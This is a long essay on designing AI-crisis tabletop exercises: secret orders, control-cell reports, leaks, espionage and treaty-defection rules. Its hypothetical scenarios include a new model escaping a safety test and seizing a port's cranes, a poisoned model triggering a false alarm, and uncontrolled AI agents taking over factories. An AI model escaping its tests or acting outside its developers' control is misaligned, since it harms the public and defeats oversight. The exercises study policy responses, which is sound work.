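The first row affected the intrusion. The Chinese government had about a 43 per cent chance of getting in against two dice, compared with about 33 per cent if each side had rolled three. The American government made the break-in more likely because it believed in the pause, but none of the four teams has enough information to work this out.

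The control cell then sends out five reports:

| Recipient | Report |
|---|---|
| All teams | The American lab says it has paused training for a month. The American government has praised the lab and asked China to follow. The Chinese government has proposed talks on AI safety. The Chinese company has cut its prices, released a coding product and advertised jobs for American researchers. |
| American lab | Your training run will probably finish next month. Security staff have found a login they cannot explain. They do not know who it was or what the intruder took. |
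| American government | Your network team has started work on the power grid. You have received no reports of trouble at the lab. |
| Chinese government | Your operators entered the American lab's network and copied a week of electricity records. The main data centre is running at full load. The records do not show what the computers are doing. |
| Chinese company | Your coding product is selling steadily. Two engineers from the American lab have applied for jobs. Both say their projects have stopped. |

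The control cell makes no false statement in any report, yet the American government suspects nothing. The Chinese government has good reason to doubt the pause, although the computers might just be serving customers. It may well decide that the American government is in on the lie, since the president has just praised the lab. Two sincere engineers have told the Chinese company that the pause is real.

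The lab has the hardest decision in turn 4. It could ask its government for help with the intruder, but investigators would want to see its logs, which would show the training run. If the lab keeps quiet, the intruder may come back. The players created this problem with two ordinary orders, and the facilitators only had to keep an accurate record of events.

The four private reports should arrive together and be about the same length. If the facilitator spends five minutes whispering to the Chinese government and ten seconds with each of the others, every player will know who attempted a secret action.

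A complete record also lets a different adjudicator rule on the same order with the same dice roll after the exercise. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes exercise software that logs every order and roll for this purpose. One test exercise, about AI agents that broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, supplied 378 logged orders for such comparisons. In the false pause, a second facilitator might rule that the intruders should have reached the training logs, which would have exposed the lie at once. The Chinese government's uncertainty would then have come as much from the first facilitator's ruling as from the dice.

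Re-ruling a turn can't show how the players would have responded to a different result. The software's test runs avoid this problem by using scripted players who never react to anything. With real players, the organisers can compare the rulings on turn 3, but they would have to replay turn 4 to see what a different ruling would lead to.

### Rooms, corners and channels

The strictest arrangement gives each team its own room. The Naval War College puts a facilitator in each room, sets up the computers so that teams can see different information, and includes room guards in its staffing plans. Teams in separate rooms need rules for talking to each other, such as each team sending one envoy to a neutral room at fixed times, with a facilitator listening. A Chinese official then can't walk over to the American lab's table and read its notes, and has to persuade someone to meet him. Envoys may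 also misreport what they heard, as happens in real diplomacy.

At the other extreme, everyone can share a room and send secret orders in writing, as in Contrary Sim, an AI exercise for a Contrary Research retreat. Its five teams debate openly for two minutes, talk privately in corners for two minutes, and then have two minutes to submit one to three secret actions on their own devices. An AI game master resolves all the actions together. A television shows the public events, and each team reads its private feedback on its own screen.

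This is cheap and very fast, perhaps too fast for a team to think about why its evidence looks odd. In a shared room, everyone can also see who is talking to whom. If the American lab and the Chinese government spend two minutes in a corner, their rivals will notice, although in reality such a meeting might stay secret for months. Players can exploit this by holding a conspicuous conversation about nothing. The false pause would still work in one room because it depends on secret orders and private reports, but a plot between two teams would be much harder to hide.

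Two teams can meet online without anyone else knowing, perhaps even the facilitator. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it harder to follow the whole state of the world in online games, with many video calls and private messages going on at once. Players were also more easily distracted, for instance by email, and tended to be less creative. The facilitators did not think these differences directly changed the stories that emerged, but this is only an impression because they did not analyse the online and in-person games separately.

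Shared documents can also reveal secrets. Anyone who can edit a Google Slides file can normally open its earlier versions, so players with edit access can still find a secret that a facilitator typed into the wrong file and then deleted. Each team needs its own file, and the master record needs to be in a separate file that no player can open.

For most AI exercises, the best compromise is probably a hybrid game, in which teams plan and write their orders separately but meet to negotiate. Two or three spare rooms and a corridor may be enough. Full separation is worth the trouble when the exercise is about secret alliances, or when the players know each other well enough to read each other's faces.

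### Two teams at one table

In Intelligence Rising, players on separate teams sometimes chose to work together. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw the players of the Chinese government and the Chinese company spend most of their turns at the same table, planning their actions together. The facilitators had introduced them as separate teams, and nobody had told them to collaborate.

The facilitators plausibly argue that merging the two teams was realistic, because the Chinese state intervenes in private firms more often than the American government does and Chinese firms tend to support the state when it asks. If they are right, the players who merged the teams understood a relationship between the Chinese state and Chinese firms that the rules left out.

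They may also have been acting out a stereotype. Of the 43 games, 21 were in Britain and 7 in the United States, and none of the in-person games was in China. Many players, most of them American or European, were less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones, and the facilitators doubted that confident portrayals were necessarily accurate. The shared table is therefore better evidence of what these players believed about China than of how a Chinese lab would behave.

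The seating may also partly explain why American companies in the game acted behind their government's back much more often than Chinese companies did. The facilitators attribute the difference to the Chinese firms' willingness to support the state, but a company team can hardly plot against its government while writing its orders at the government's table. Organisers could test this by running some games in which all four teams write their orders in separate rooms, and seeing whether the Chinese company starts to keep secrets.

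Even a loyal company has things to hide from its government, such as a failed training run or a budget it has exaggerated. The government has secrets too, and an intelligence service might well refuse to show stolen records to a company. In the false pause, if the two Chinese teams shared a table, they would immediately compare the electricity records with the engineers' story. They might guess that the lab was hiding a training run from most of its own staff. The American government and the American lab would still be deceiving each other in separate rooms, so China would gain an advantage partly because of the seating.

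The close relationship between the Chinese government and the company may be realistic, but letting them share everything from the start is a flaw. The players should have to build that relationship during the game. The government could use a policy action to form a joint committee with the company, or nationalise it, as government players in Intelligence Rising often tried to do towards the end. After that, the two teams could share a table and read each other's reports. Until then, they would meet only during negotiations, like everyone else. The American teams should have the same option, since American government players often spent the early turns trying to persuade the companies to join forces with them.

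## How do briefings, news and leaks give players a partial picture?

At the end of the false pause, each team had very little information beyond a few sentences from the control cell. Choosing those sentences is a large part of the control cell's job.

*Organising a Cyber Crisis Management Exercise* (2021), a guide from France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, describes a method in which organisers fill in a timetable from right to left. They start with the reaction they want, then choose which player should receive the message and who in the simulated world would send it. Next they write the text, and finally they choose the channel and the time. In the sample script, a manager phones at 9.32 because her staff are locked out of their computers. At 10.45 the communications manager hears that a photo of a locked screen is on social media, and at 11.30 a journalist rings.

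This order suits a drill, in which staff practise a response already judged correct. It is a poor way to find out what people would do, because the organisers choose the evidence to produce a particular answer. For an AI crisis exercise, the control cell should start from the master record and ask who could have noticed the event, what they would make of it and whom they would tell. The column for expected reactions is still worth filling in as a prediction. If the control cell expected the government to phone the lab but the government mobilised the navy, the debrief can start with that difference.

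ANSSI also warns against sending every message to the same player. In a lab team, a strange test result could go to the head of safety and a journalist's question to the press officer. The organisers can then see whether the two share what they know before the press officer answers.

### One event, three documents

Suppose the false pause continues into turn 4, and the American lab finishes its training run. On the 12th of the month the new model escapes from a safety test, enters the network of a Dutch port operator and stops the cranes for 40 minutes, until the lab's staff cut it off. Nobody outside the lab knows the model exists.

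| Document | Arrives | Text | What is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headline, to all teams | Turn 4 | Dutch minister suspects Russia after hackers stop port cranes | The minister is guessing |
| Intelligence brief, to the American government | Turn 5 | A Dutch partner service reports that an intruder controlled a port operator's cranes for 40 minutes on the 12th and made no ransom demand. The intruder moved faster than any criminal group the service knows. The service judges with moderate confidence that a state was responsible. | The Dutch service has never heard of the model, so it does not suspect the lab |
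| Company statement, to all teams | Turn 5 | On the 12th, our staff stopped an automated test that had mistakenly sent traffic to an outside network. No customer lost any data. We are not training any new models. | The lab leaves out the port and the new model. The last sentence is true, because the run has finished |

The control cell writes only the headline and the brief. The players in the lab team write the lab's statement, because deciding how far to mislead people is part of their role. The control cell should write statements only for organisations that nobody plays, such as the port operator.

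The headline arrives a month before the brief, so the American government has to answer questions about Russia before it has any evidence. If the brief came first, the turn would be much easier. The brief and the statement give the same date, and an alert government team could work out most of the story by comparing them. The control cell should check that some combination of reports or enquiries leads to the truth, because otherwise players can only guess.

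The master record should also give the reason for each gap. The Dutch service leaves out the lab because it doesn't know, so sending investigators to the port may help. The lab leaves out the port because it is hiding something, so the government will need to pressure the company or find an insider who will talk.

Labelling a judgement in a brief "moderate confidence" means nothing unless the control cell decides how often such judgements are right. If it tells players at the start that the figure is 70 per cent, it has to write some wrong briefs, rolling dice once for each judgement to decide whether it is right and recording the result. If every brief turns out to be correct, players will learn to ignore the label.

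The control cell also needs to know where each agency got its evidence. Suppose the government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state stopped the cranes. Two services, each right 70 per cent of the time, then both blame a state. If they worked independently, the chance that a state was responsible rises to about 84 per cent (0.49 ÷ 0.58). If one based its finding on the other's report, the chance is still 70 per cent. A good player will ask the second service how it knows, and the facilitator should have an answer ready.

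Deliberately false information in an exercise should come from someone in the simulated world. Afnic's *The REMPAR25 cybersecurity exercise* (2025) describes a French drill in which around a thousand organisations took part. ANSSI built a fake news site, a fake television channel and a working social network on which players could reply to posts. One planted post, in capital letters, blamed Russian or Chinese hackers. In another message, an attacker posing as a cybersecurity firm asked for access to the data centre. Players who believed either message had misjudged its sender, which also happens in real crises. If the facilitator had presented the same information as fact, players would have had good reason to distrust every later ruling.

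Players can also go wrong when nobody lies to them. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) reports on a crisis exercise that the agency held for about 200 professionals in February 2025, to coincide with the Paris AI summit. The facilitators' file, marked "Do not distribute to the players", begins with a phase of "concealed time" before play starts, in which a state-backed group gets inside an AI supplier and poisons a model's training data. The players first encounter unrelated thieves, who use a known flaw in the supplier's office assistant to steal a finance company's data. Later, the poisoned model sets off a false alarm that forces an airport to evacuate. Players who assume that the supplier's problems all have one cause will wrongly blame the thieves for the false alarm.

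### One room and one script

All this writing takes time, and RAND avoids most of it by putting all the players in one room, giving them the same briefing and relying on the script to create uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, held over two months from spring 2025. The format adapts RAND's "Day After" method, which began in studies of nuclear proliferation and related problems, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*.

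The format allows 10 to 16 players. Each run took two hours, and the players did not need to prepare. They played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In each turn, an expert briefed the players and answered questions, and the players discussed courses of action that their fictional staffs had prepared.

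In turn 1, a cyberattack has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. An intelligence assessment describes similar attacks worldwide, but nobody knows who is responsible. In turn 2, a week later, the players learn that the attack was carried out by uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread through computer systems around the world and started taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

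In every run the players argued about who was to blame, because each possible culprit called for a response incompatible with the others. If China had done it, they saw an act of war and wanted to act forcefully to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

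The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was guilty, such as strengthening defences for infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to disable dangerous robots. They also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses. A line such as "Further attacks are possible", which a facilitator might add to a briefing out of habit, could therefore have helped to start a war in this exercise.

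RAND deliberately withheld the culprit's identity in turn 1 and asked the players how to respond to the uncertainty, so it was predictable that they would discuss attribution. The wide differences between their responses are more informative, although Smith and colleagues do not count how many players favoured each response. The four groups also had quite different members. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials, 11 of them in the fourth run, while 9 of the 12 people in the third run were junior analysts. All four groups struggled with the same question, so the problem probably wasn't peculiar to one set of people.

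RAND has used the format heavily since then, and its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the total at hundreds of simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the same series, covers ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Again the advice depended on unsettled judgements, including whether AI adds to existing biological threats or transforms them. The capability players wanted most was better biological surveillance and early warning, which is another request for information. In November, *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) added findings from 26 games about economic disruption.

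RAND's European branch used the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played a Cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had funded, for cyberattacks. The ministers had no trustworthy way to test the model themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them.

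But the officials all played ministers, so none of them was making the developer's choice. A script can withhold a fact, but unless a facilitator improvises, it can't respond when players offer the developer immunity, threaten its funding or catch it in a contradiction. Robot Insurgency had the same limitation with China. Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to Beijing, but nobody in the room could respond for China.

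Live opponents deceive other players without the organisers having to plan it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that company players in Intelligence Rising stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority in their own decisions. A single event can also include live opponents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an April 2025 exercise in Washington where players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI lab. Some played American agencies, including the CIA, and others played foreign powers such as China. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. An AI opponent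 can select what to conceal, and the organisers don't have to recruit a second team of experts.

The other weakness of RAND's format is that it gives every player the same information. The CIA director hears the same briefing as the Treasury secretary, so neither has a secret to reveal or keep. Giving each player one private card would fix much of this. The Commerce secretary's card might state that a lab reported a missing AI agent three days before the attack and that her department filed the report without reading it. She could clear China by revealing this, but it would damage her reputation. Twelve such cards would take an afternoon to write, and the exercise would still fit in one room.

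Players also learn who the culprit is at a fixed point in the game, so those who spent turn 1 investigating find out no sooner than those who spent it mobilising. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs could give players the means to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. It would also be wise to leave the title "Robot Insurgency" off the invitations, since it hints at the culprit.

A fixed script does, however, let organisers compare how different groups respond to nearly the same starting evidence (RAND made small changes between runs). In a closed exercise with live opponents, two groups are unlikely to face the same crisis by turn 3. RAND's format is therefore a good way to learn what officials would want to know, but a much weaker way to learn what they would tell each other.

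### Who plays the public?

In two of the four Robot Insurgency runs, players tried to predict how the public would react. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared vigilantes would wreck systems the country needed to end the crisis. They did not agree, and no one in the room could speak for the public.

The listing for a Montreal session of the AI Futures Project's exercise, Omega Labs' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, includes a role for "the press and public" alongside the US government, an AI company's leaders and safety team, China, and the AIs. A facilitator known as "Reality" plays everyone else. The combined role is a simple way to make sure somebody speaks for ordinary people, but it also means the same player decides what the newspapers print and how their readers respond. Real governments worry that the public will misunderstand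 or ignore a story. The exercise is unlikely to reproduce such misunderstandings, because the player who responds to a story also wrote it.

In Watch the Skies, a megagame (a team game for dozens of players or more) about contact with aliens, one player runs a separate global news network and writes hourly bulletins based on interviews with the other players. This leaves the control cell with less to write, and mistakes in the news arise naturally during play. A minister may lie to the reporter, a general may refuse to comment, or the reporter may miss the real story because she is in the wrong room. In a closed exercise, the reporter must never see the master record, because her questions would give away what is in it.

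A reporter still needs readers whose opinions matter. In the playtest of The Endgame, three of the 40 or so players formed a team called The Public. For two rounds they did little except complain and worry. Then they decided to launch some kind of coup against the US government, and the game ended with the coup's outcome unresolved.

The public team probably found little to do because the other teams didn't need anything from the public. The rules did not hold it back, since any team could declare almost any action. The Endgame had earlier included the European Union, whose players also found little to do. A game designer who attended the playtest later suggested replacing the single public team with leaders of labour, human-rights and anti-AI groups, each with influence over a section of the population. He also wanted spectators who could vote.

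This approach seems right as long as each leader controls something another team wants. A union leader could call data-centre electricians out on strike, and the lab would lose a research unit for a turn. A campaigner could organise a boycott that cuts the lab's budget. Before an election, the government would need both of them. Teams would then have a reason to brief, flatter and lie to the public.

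In a small exercise, one journalist, two such leaders and a shared feed of posts like the one in REMPAR25 would probably be enough. A chatbot can write a day's posts in minutes. It should work only from the public reports, because a post based on the master record would be an accidental leak.

### Leaks and whistleblowers

Deliberate leaks need rules, because secrets get out more easily when more people know them. In the false pause, the lab told 40 employees that training was continuing. If each has a 2 per cent chance of talking in a given month, independently of the others, the chance that at least one talks is about 55 per cent (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). With only ten employees, it is about 18 per cent. A facilitator can approximate these odds by rolling a six-sided die, with the secret leaking on a 4, 5 or 6 if 40 employees know it and only on a 6 if ten do.

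Limiting how many people know a secret should slow the lab's work. Suppose the lab needs one more success to finish a training run, and each research unit rolls one die, which succeeds on a 5 or 6. With 40 people, the lab can use six units and has a 91 per cent chance of finishing this month. With ten people, it can use only two units, and the chance falls to 56 per cent. The lab's players then have to decide how much speed to give up for secrecy. The control cell should set the odds before play and roll every turn, so that the lab's precautions affect the outcome.

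Dice can't have a guilty conscience, so it is better still to give the decision to a player. The organisers could add a safety engineer to the lab team, with a private briefing and the right to send orders that her colleagues don't see. After the port incident she might have these choices:

| What the engineer does | Who learns the secret | Evidence | Risk to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complains to the lab's leaders | Nobody new | They already have it | They may cut off her access to the model |
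| Reports privately to the government | American government | Test records | The lab identifies her on a 6 |
| Tips off the journalist anonymously | The journalist, and all teams if she publishes | None, so the lab can deny it | The lab identifies her on a 5 or 6 |
| Gives the journalist documents under her own name | The journalist, and all teams if she publishes | Test records | She loses her job at once |

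Players may leak too readily because they have no salary or career to lose, so the exercise has to give leaking consequences that they will feel. An engineer who loses her job for leaking can no longer read the test records or argue for a delay from inside the lab, and her former colleagues may well be less careful without her. She should stay in the game, perhaps joining the journalist or the campaigner with what she knows.

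A leak should have consequences for everyone else too. If the story of the secret training run comes out, the president turns out to have praised a lie, and the lab may lose staff. The Chinese government can make sense of the stolen electricity records it holds. An engineer who only wanted to warn her own country has also told its rival how far ahead the lab is, which is a good reason to try the private report first.

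A whole team can also use a leak as a tactic. In Contrary Research's sim, the sample actions include leaking internal safety concerns to the *Washington Post* to put pressure on regulators. After every round, the AI game master updates each team's four private scores in response to what all the teams did, so a leak can help or hurt the team that arranged it. But each team submits its actions together, so an employee who wants to defy her own company has no separate move under the rules.

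Outsiders may notice that something is wrong even if nobody talks. ANSSI's sample script has two versions of a call from the national cybersecurity agency. If the players have reported the attack, the agency calls about an hour later to offer help. If they have kept quiet, it calls because it has seen a post on social media, and asks them to confirm that something has happened. The control cell could prepare a similar pair of calls for the port incident. A Dutch investigator would ask for the lab's logs if the lab had confessed, or ask where its model was on the 12th if it had said nothing.

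## How do exercises simulate espionage and secret cheating?

A whistleblower decides what to reveal and to whom, so a team that wants a particular secret, such as whether a rival is training an unannounced model, has to send spies. The team names a target and commits resources it could have used elsewhere. The spies face the target's defences, and the facilitator tells the team the result.

If spying doesn't use up an action, every team will spy on every other team in every turn. In Intelligence Rising, an intrusion takes up one of a team's two policy actions, so a government that hacks a lab gives up a law or a trade deal that turn. A spying order should include a question as well as a target. If a team writes only "we spy on the American lab", the facilitator has to choose which secret to give away. With a question such as "Is the lab training a model larger than any it has released?",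 the facilitator can look up the answer in the master record.

A facilitator can rate a lab's defences using the five security levels in a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report is about protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. A lab at level 5 should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

The obvious rule, which gives a lab one defensive die per security level, makes level-5 labs too easy to break into. Under the dice rules of the false pause, an intruder with three dice gets in 56 per cent of the time against level 1 and 19 per cent against level 5. A spy service that tried every turn for four turns would therefore have a 57 per cent chance of getting into the best-defended lab in the world. The facilitator could rule instead that nobody gets into a level-5 lab without an insider's help.

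Few labs should start that high. RAND warned that adequate security would take much more investment than labs were on course to make. Participants in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) still worried that security at leading AI companies lagged behind the growing strategic value of their weights. Level 2 or 3 seems a fair guess for an exercise set in 2027, and a lab that wants to raise its level should have to give up some research.

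### Reports that can be wrong

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival lab has a secret project. When a project exists, the government's spies detect it 60 per cent of the time. When there is none, they still report one 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because an engineer boasted to the wrong person. If the government faced this situation 100 times, it could expect these results:

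| | Spies report a project | Spies report nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project exists | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| No project | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

A positive report raises the government's estimate from 30 to 72 per cent, because 18 of the 25 positive reports are true. If the spies report nothing, the estimate falls to 16 per cent, because a project exists in 12 of those 75 cases.

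A simpler rule would be to roll for success and tell the team the truth only if the roll succeeds. The government would then have a 60 per cent chance of learning for certain whether there is a project. Otherwise, it would know that its spies had failed and would still think a project 30 per cent likely. It would never hold a false report, which removes most of what makes intelligence hard to use. A government that sabotages a lab whenever its spies report a project would hit an innocent lab in 28 per cent of cases under the first rule, and never under this one. If every report is true, the government also has no reason to ask the lab for an explanation, and the lab gains nothing by building a decoy.

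When reports can be wrong, a second one is worth getting. If another group of spies works independently and has the same error rates, a second positive report raises the estimated probability that a project exists from 72 to 94 per cent, and if the group reports nothing, the estimate falls to 53 per cent. The government has to decide whether to use another action and wait another turn while any project gets closer to completion.

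A facilitator who finds false reports too much trouble can at least say "Your agents found no sign of a project" both when a search fails and when there is no project to find. Positive reports are still certain to be true, but a negative report leaves a 15 per cent chance that the project exists, and the team can't tell whether its spies failed.

The full version needs only a ten-sided die. If the project exists, the spies report it on a roll of 1 to 6, and if it doesn't, they report one only on a 1. The facilitator has to roll out of sight, since a player who sees a 4 and then receives a positive report knows the report is true. The team should know roughly how often its spies are wrong, much as readers of an intelligence brief are given confidence labels.

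A false report can come from an honest mistake. In the master record, 30 engineers might have moved to a locked floor to work on a confidential contract for a bank. The source reports the locked floor accurately but guesses wrongly at the reason. If the team investigates further, it can discover the bank contract.

The same report is weaker evidence when the project was unlikely to begin with. If the government had thought a project only 5 per cent likely, a positive report would raise its estimate to 24 per cent. A government that searches ten innocent labs has a 65 per cent chance of receiving at least one false report, so a team that spies on everybody will need a way to decide which reports to ignore.

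### How intelligence services teach it

The CIA trains analysts with tabletop games, and some of the games' rules would improve an AI exercise. The CIA's *Cloaks, Daggers, and Dice* (2016), prepared remarks for a conference panel, describes a card game that one instructor made to introduce analysts to intelligence-gathering methods they might not have heard of.

In that game, the CIA's *Collection Deck* (2012), a method works only if it suits both the type of problem (political, military, economic or weapons) and its difficulty. The other players then act as "the system" and create obstacles, such as a ground station failure that makes a satellite unusable. They can also challenge a player to explain how the method could work against that problem, and the facilitator decides whether the explanation is feasible.

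AI exercises need a similar rule. Without one, a team can write "we use satellites to find out what the model can do" and reach for the dice. A control cell could start from something like this:

| Method | What it can show | What it will miss | What could mislead the spies | How the target might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A new data centre, or a change in its activity | What the computers are doing | A surge in ordinary customers | It probably won't |
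| Intrusion into the lab's network | The files the intruder reaches | Plans that nobody has written down | A proposal the lab has since dropped | Strange logins |
| Recruited insider | What that person sees and hears | Work that the lab hides from most staff | Office gossip | An employee reports the approach |
| Public records and job adverts | Power contracts and hiring | Secret work by existing staff | A building the lab later cancels | It won't |

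The Collection Deck is less helpful for simulating errors. Its "Misinformed Source" card cancels a method that relies on a human source, so the player learns at once that the source was unreliable, whereas in real life the player might well have believed the source. A control cell could keep the card hidden from the player and pass on what the source said.

Access also takes time to build. In the CIA's *Collection* (2017), a board game in which analysts work together on several crises, players work on their relationship with a collecting agency before they ask it for anything. In the rulebook's example, an analyst has done this four times with one agency, so she rolls four ten-sided dice and gets a report if any comes up below 6. Her chance is 94 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if she had done it only once. Each attempt to build the relationship uses one of her two actions for the turn.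 If an AI exercise worked this way, a government that began cultivating sources in turn 1 would have good odds of getting a report by turn 3, while one that waited for the crisis would roll only one die.

The CIA's *Kingpin* (2016) is closer to a closed exercise. One team hides the Mexican drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán and the other hunts him. Screens separate the teams, and a referee sees both sides. The hunters start with people he trusts, such as relatives and guards, and follow leads from them. Both teams can put down markers that record the turn in which a search last succeeded or failed.

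Old searches lose their value in an AI exercise too. Suppose the spies found nothing and the government's estimate of the chance that a lab has a secret project fell to 16 per cent. If a lab without one has a 10 per cent chance of starting one each turn, the estimate should rise to 32 per cent after two turns, slightly higher than before the search. A team that relies on the old report is making a realistic mistake, and because the record is dated, the facilitators can point it out in the debrief.

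In The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Kevin Davies (2023) describes Sub Rosa, a board game he designed for new defence intelligence staff. Three to five players divide five kinds of intelligence collection among themselves, including human sources and intercepted signals, while deadlines approach and the government's priorities change. They then combine what they have into an assessment, and a die roll decides whether the customer accepts it, so even good intelligence can fail to persuade. Acceptance is less likely if the collection is incomplete or the players have skipped the proper analysis.

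An AI exercise can do without this die because a player acts as the president, who receives the intelligence. Another player can run the intelligence service, read the reports and try to convince the president. A president who has just praised a lab for pausing its training may not want to hear that the lab is still training.

### Hackers, insiders and stolen models

The control cell should roll separately for whether the spies succeed and whether the victim notices. If one roll decides both, every detected theft fails, so no team ever has to explain why it has someone else's model. The victim should have to use another action to trace a strange login, like the one in the false pause.

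An intruder who stays in the network should risk being detected each turn. If the victim notices the intruder on a die roll of 5 or 6, the chance of detection is one in three for an intruder who leaves after one turn and about 70 per cent for one who stays for three. A thief can then choose between taking a few emails and leaving, or staying long enough to copy the whole model. Victims should also get false alarms, because otherwise every strange login proves that somebody is spying.

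Facilitators will struggle to rate intrusions accurately. An Atlantic Council article on cyber wargaming identifies two sources of uncertainty, the "turbulent character" of cyber tools and "segmented knowledge" about them. A routine software update could end an intrusion that had worked for months. The control cell might therefore roll a die each turn for every team with access to a rival's network. On a 1, the team would lose its access, and the control cell would not tell the victim that the intrusion had happened.

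Recruiting an insider should take more actions at first, but the insider should then report every turn without using another action. Two actions to recruit one would be reasonable. The control cell has to decide who the insider is, because that determines what he can know. If the lab in the false pause has 1,000 employees, only 4 per cent of them know that training continues, so a spy chief who recruits one at random will probably get a source who sincerely believes it has stopped. Someone who schedules the lab's computers would be a better target, but may be more likely to report the approach. If the lab discovers the insider, its players should be able to leave him in place and write false documents for him to find.

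The control cell also needs a rule for what a thief gains. A government that steals a model's weights can run the model at once if it has enough chips, but it may not know how to build the next one. Stolen research methods speed up the thief's own projects without giving it a finished model. In a game with a technology tree, stolen weights could give the thief the victim's current products, and stolen methods could count as two free successes towards the next advance. The victim still has its research after a theft, so no loss alerts it.

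### Espionage in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events in their games of Intelligence Rising. The thieves often acted in secret, and their victims frequently found out only near the end, when they faced the prospect that everything they had achieved might count for nothing. Teams also often secretly broke promises they had made in public.

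The study's evidence for this is mostly what the three facilitators, who had also designed the game, remembered from almost 200 hours of play. The organisers encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and rating themes such as espionage and agreements between states, but they have forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

The method was careful, given these limits. Alexander Saeri, an author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator his own old forms to reread. Each facilitator listed his answers alone before the three met to group them. However, they had been sharing lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. A dramatic betrayal is also easier to remember after three years than a turn in which everybody kept their word. The study describes frequency in phrases such as "most games",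 so a designer can't learn from it whether teams broke a third of their promises or two-thirds.

Teams submitted their secret actions to the facilitators, who therefore knew about cheating that the victims never discovered. The facilitators presumably also had a lot of influence over when a theft came to light, so the late surprises were partly a product of how they ran the game. If victims had rolled every turn to notice an intruder, many would have found out sooner.

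The rules may also have encouraged spying. Each team has a score for cyber power, and the player slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, suggest using it to hack other players or to defend against them. This gives a team with a high score a reason to hack others. But the score can't be the whole explanation, because Avin and colleagues report that espionage and secret research also came up in the earlier free-form games, which had no such scores.

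Most of the players already knew a lot about AI. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. The groups came from universities, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, among others, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues list no category for governments or intelligence services. The games are decent evidence that informed people see theft as an obvious move in an AI race, but much weaker evidence of how often a real government would try it, because a real spy chief has to consider that agents could be arrested and alliances ruined.

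### The defection check

Exercises also test whether teams comply with treaties. If the teams agree to stop training larger models, for example, the facilitator asks each party in secret whether it is complying. Cheating is harder if the treaty provides for good verification, such as inspectors in data centres. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that at least one party usually defected.

Only a few games produced an agreement to check, so "usually" describes a small number of treaties. If four parties sign a treaty and each independently has a 16 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that "at least one" cheats is about 50 per cent (1 − 0.84⁴). The facilitators could therefore have seen defection after most treaties even if each signatory was honest four times out of five.

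Asking teams whether they want to cheat may cause some of the cheating. A team normally has to think of breaking a promise and write an order, but in a defection check the facilitator offers it the chance. Some players will take the offer as a hint, and others will find a treaty that everyone obeys dull. There is still a good argument for asking. Players with two actions and half an hour may keep a treaty only because they are busy with something else, whereas a real lab under a training limit would be tempted every day.

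According to the slides, a team wins if it safely develops a transformative AI system, or if one of its scores stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if anyone develops such a system without enough safety work. The slides list no way for all the teams to win together.

In one online game, a player's misunderstanding of secret actions helped to destroy a treaty. The American team had spent several turns building an agreement to stop research into more powerful AI. The Chinese team then came close to winning on cyber power, so the Americans agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into a forbidden cyber weapon. Alphabet started work on human-level AI instead. Its player meant to do this in secret but didn't know how, so everybody saw it, and China attacked. One of the American players concluded afterwards that a Chinese victory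 would have been better than a disaster for everyone, and wanted a version of the game that all the teams could win.

A defection check would have missed another deception in the same game. At a hurried moment, the Chinese player posted a revised draft of the treaty that left out China's promise not to hack anyone. The American player signed it without noticing, so China's later hacking did not, strictly speaking, break the treaty.

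Real signatories may behave no better than the players. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. A government that expects its rival to gain a permanent lead has a strong motive to cheat, even without a rule about scores. But it's impossible to tell from the Intelligence Rising results how much of the cheating came from that motive and how much from the rules, so they are poor evidence that a real AI treaty would fail. The check is still useful for teaching, because a team that expects the question has a reason to argue about inspections before it signs.

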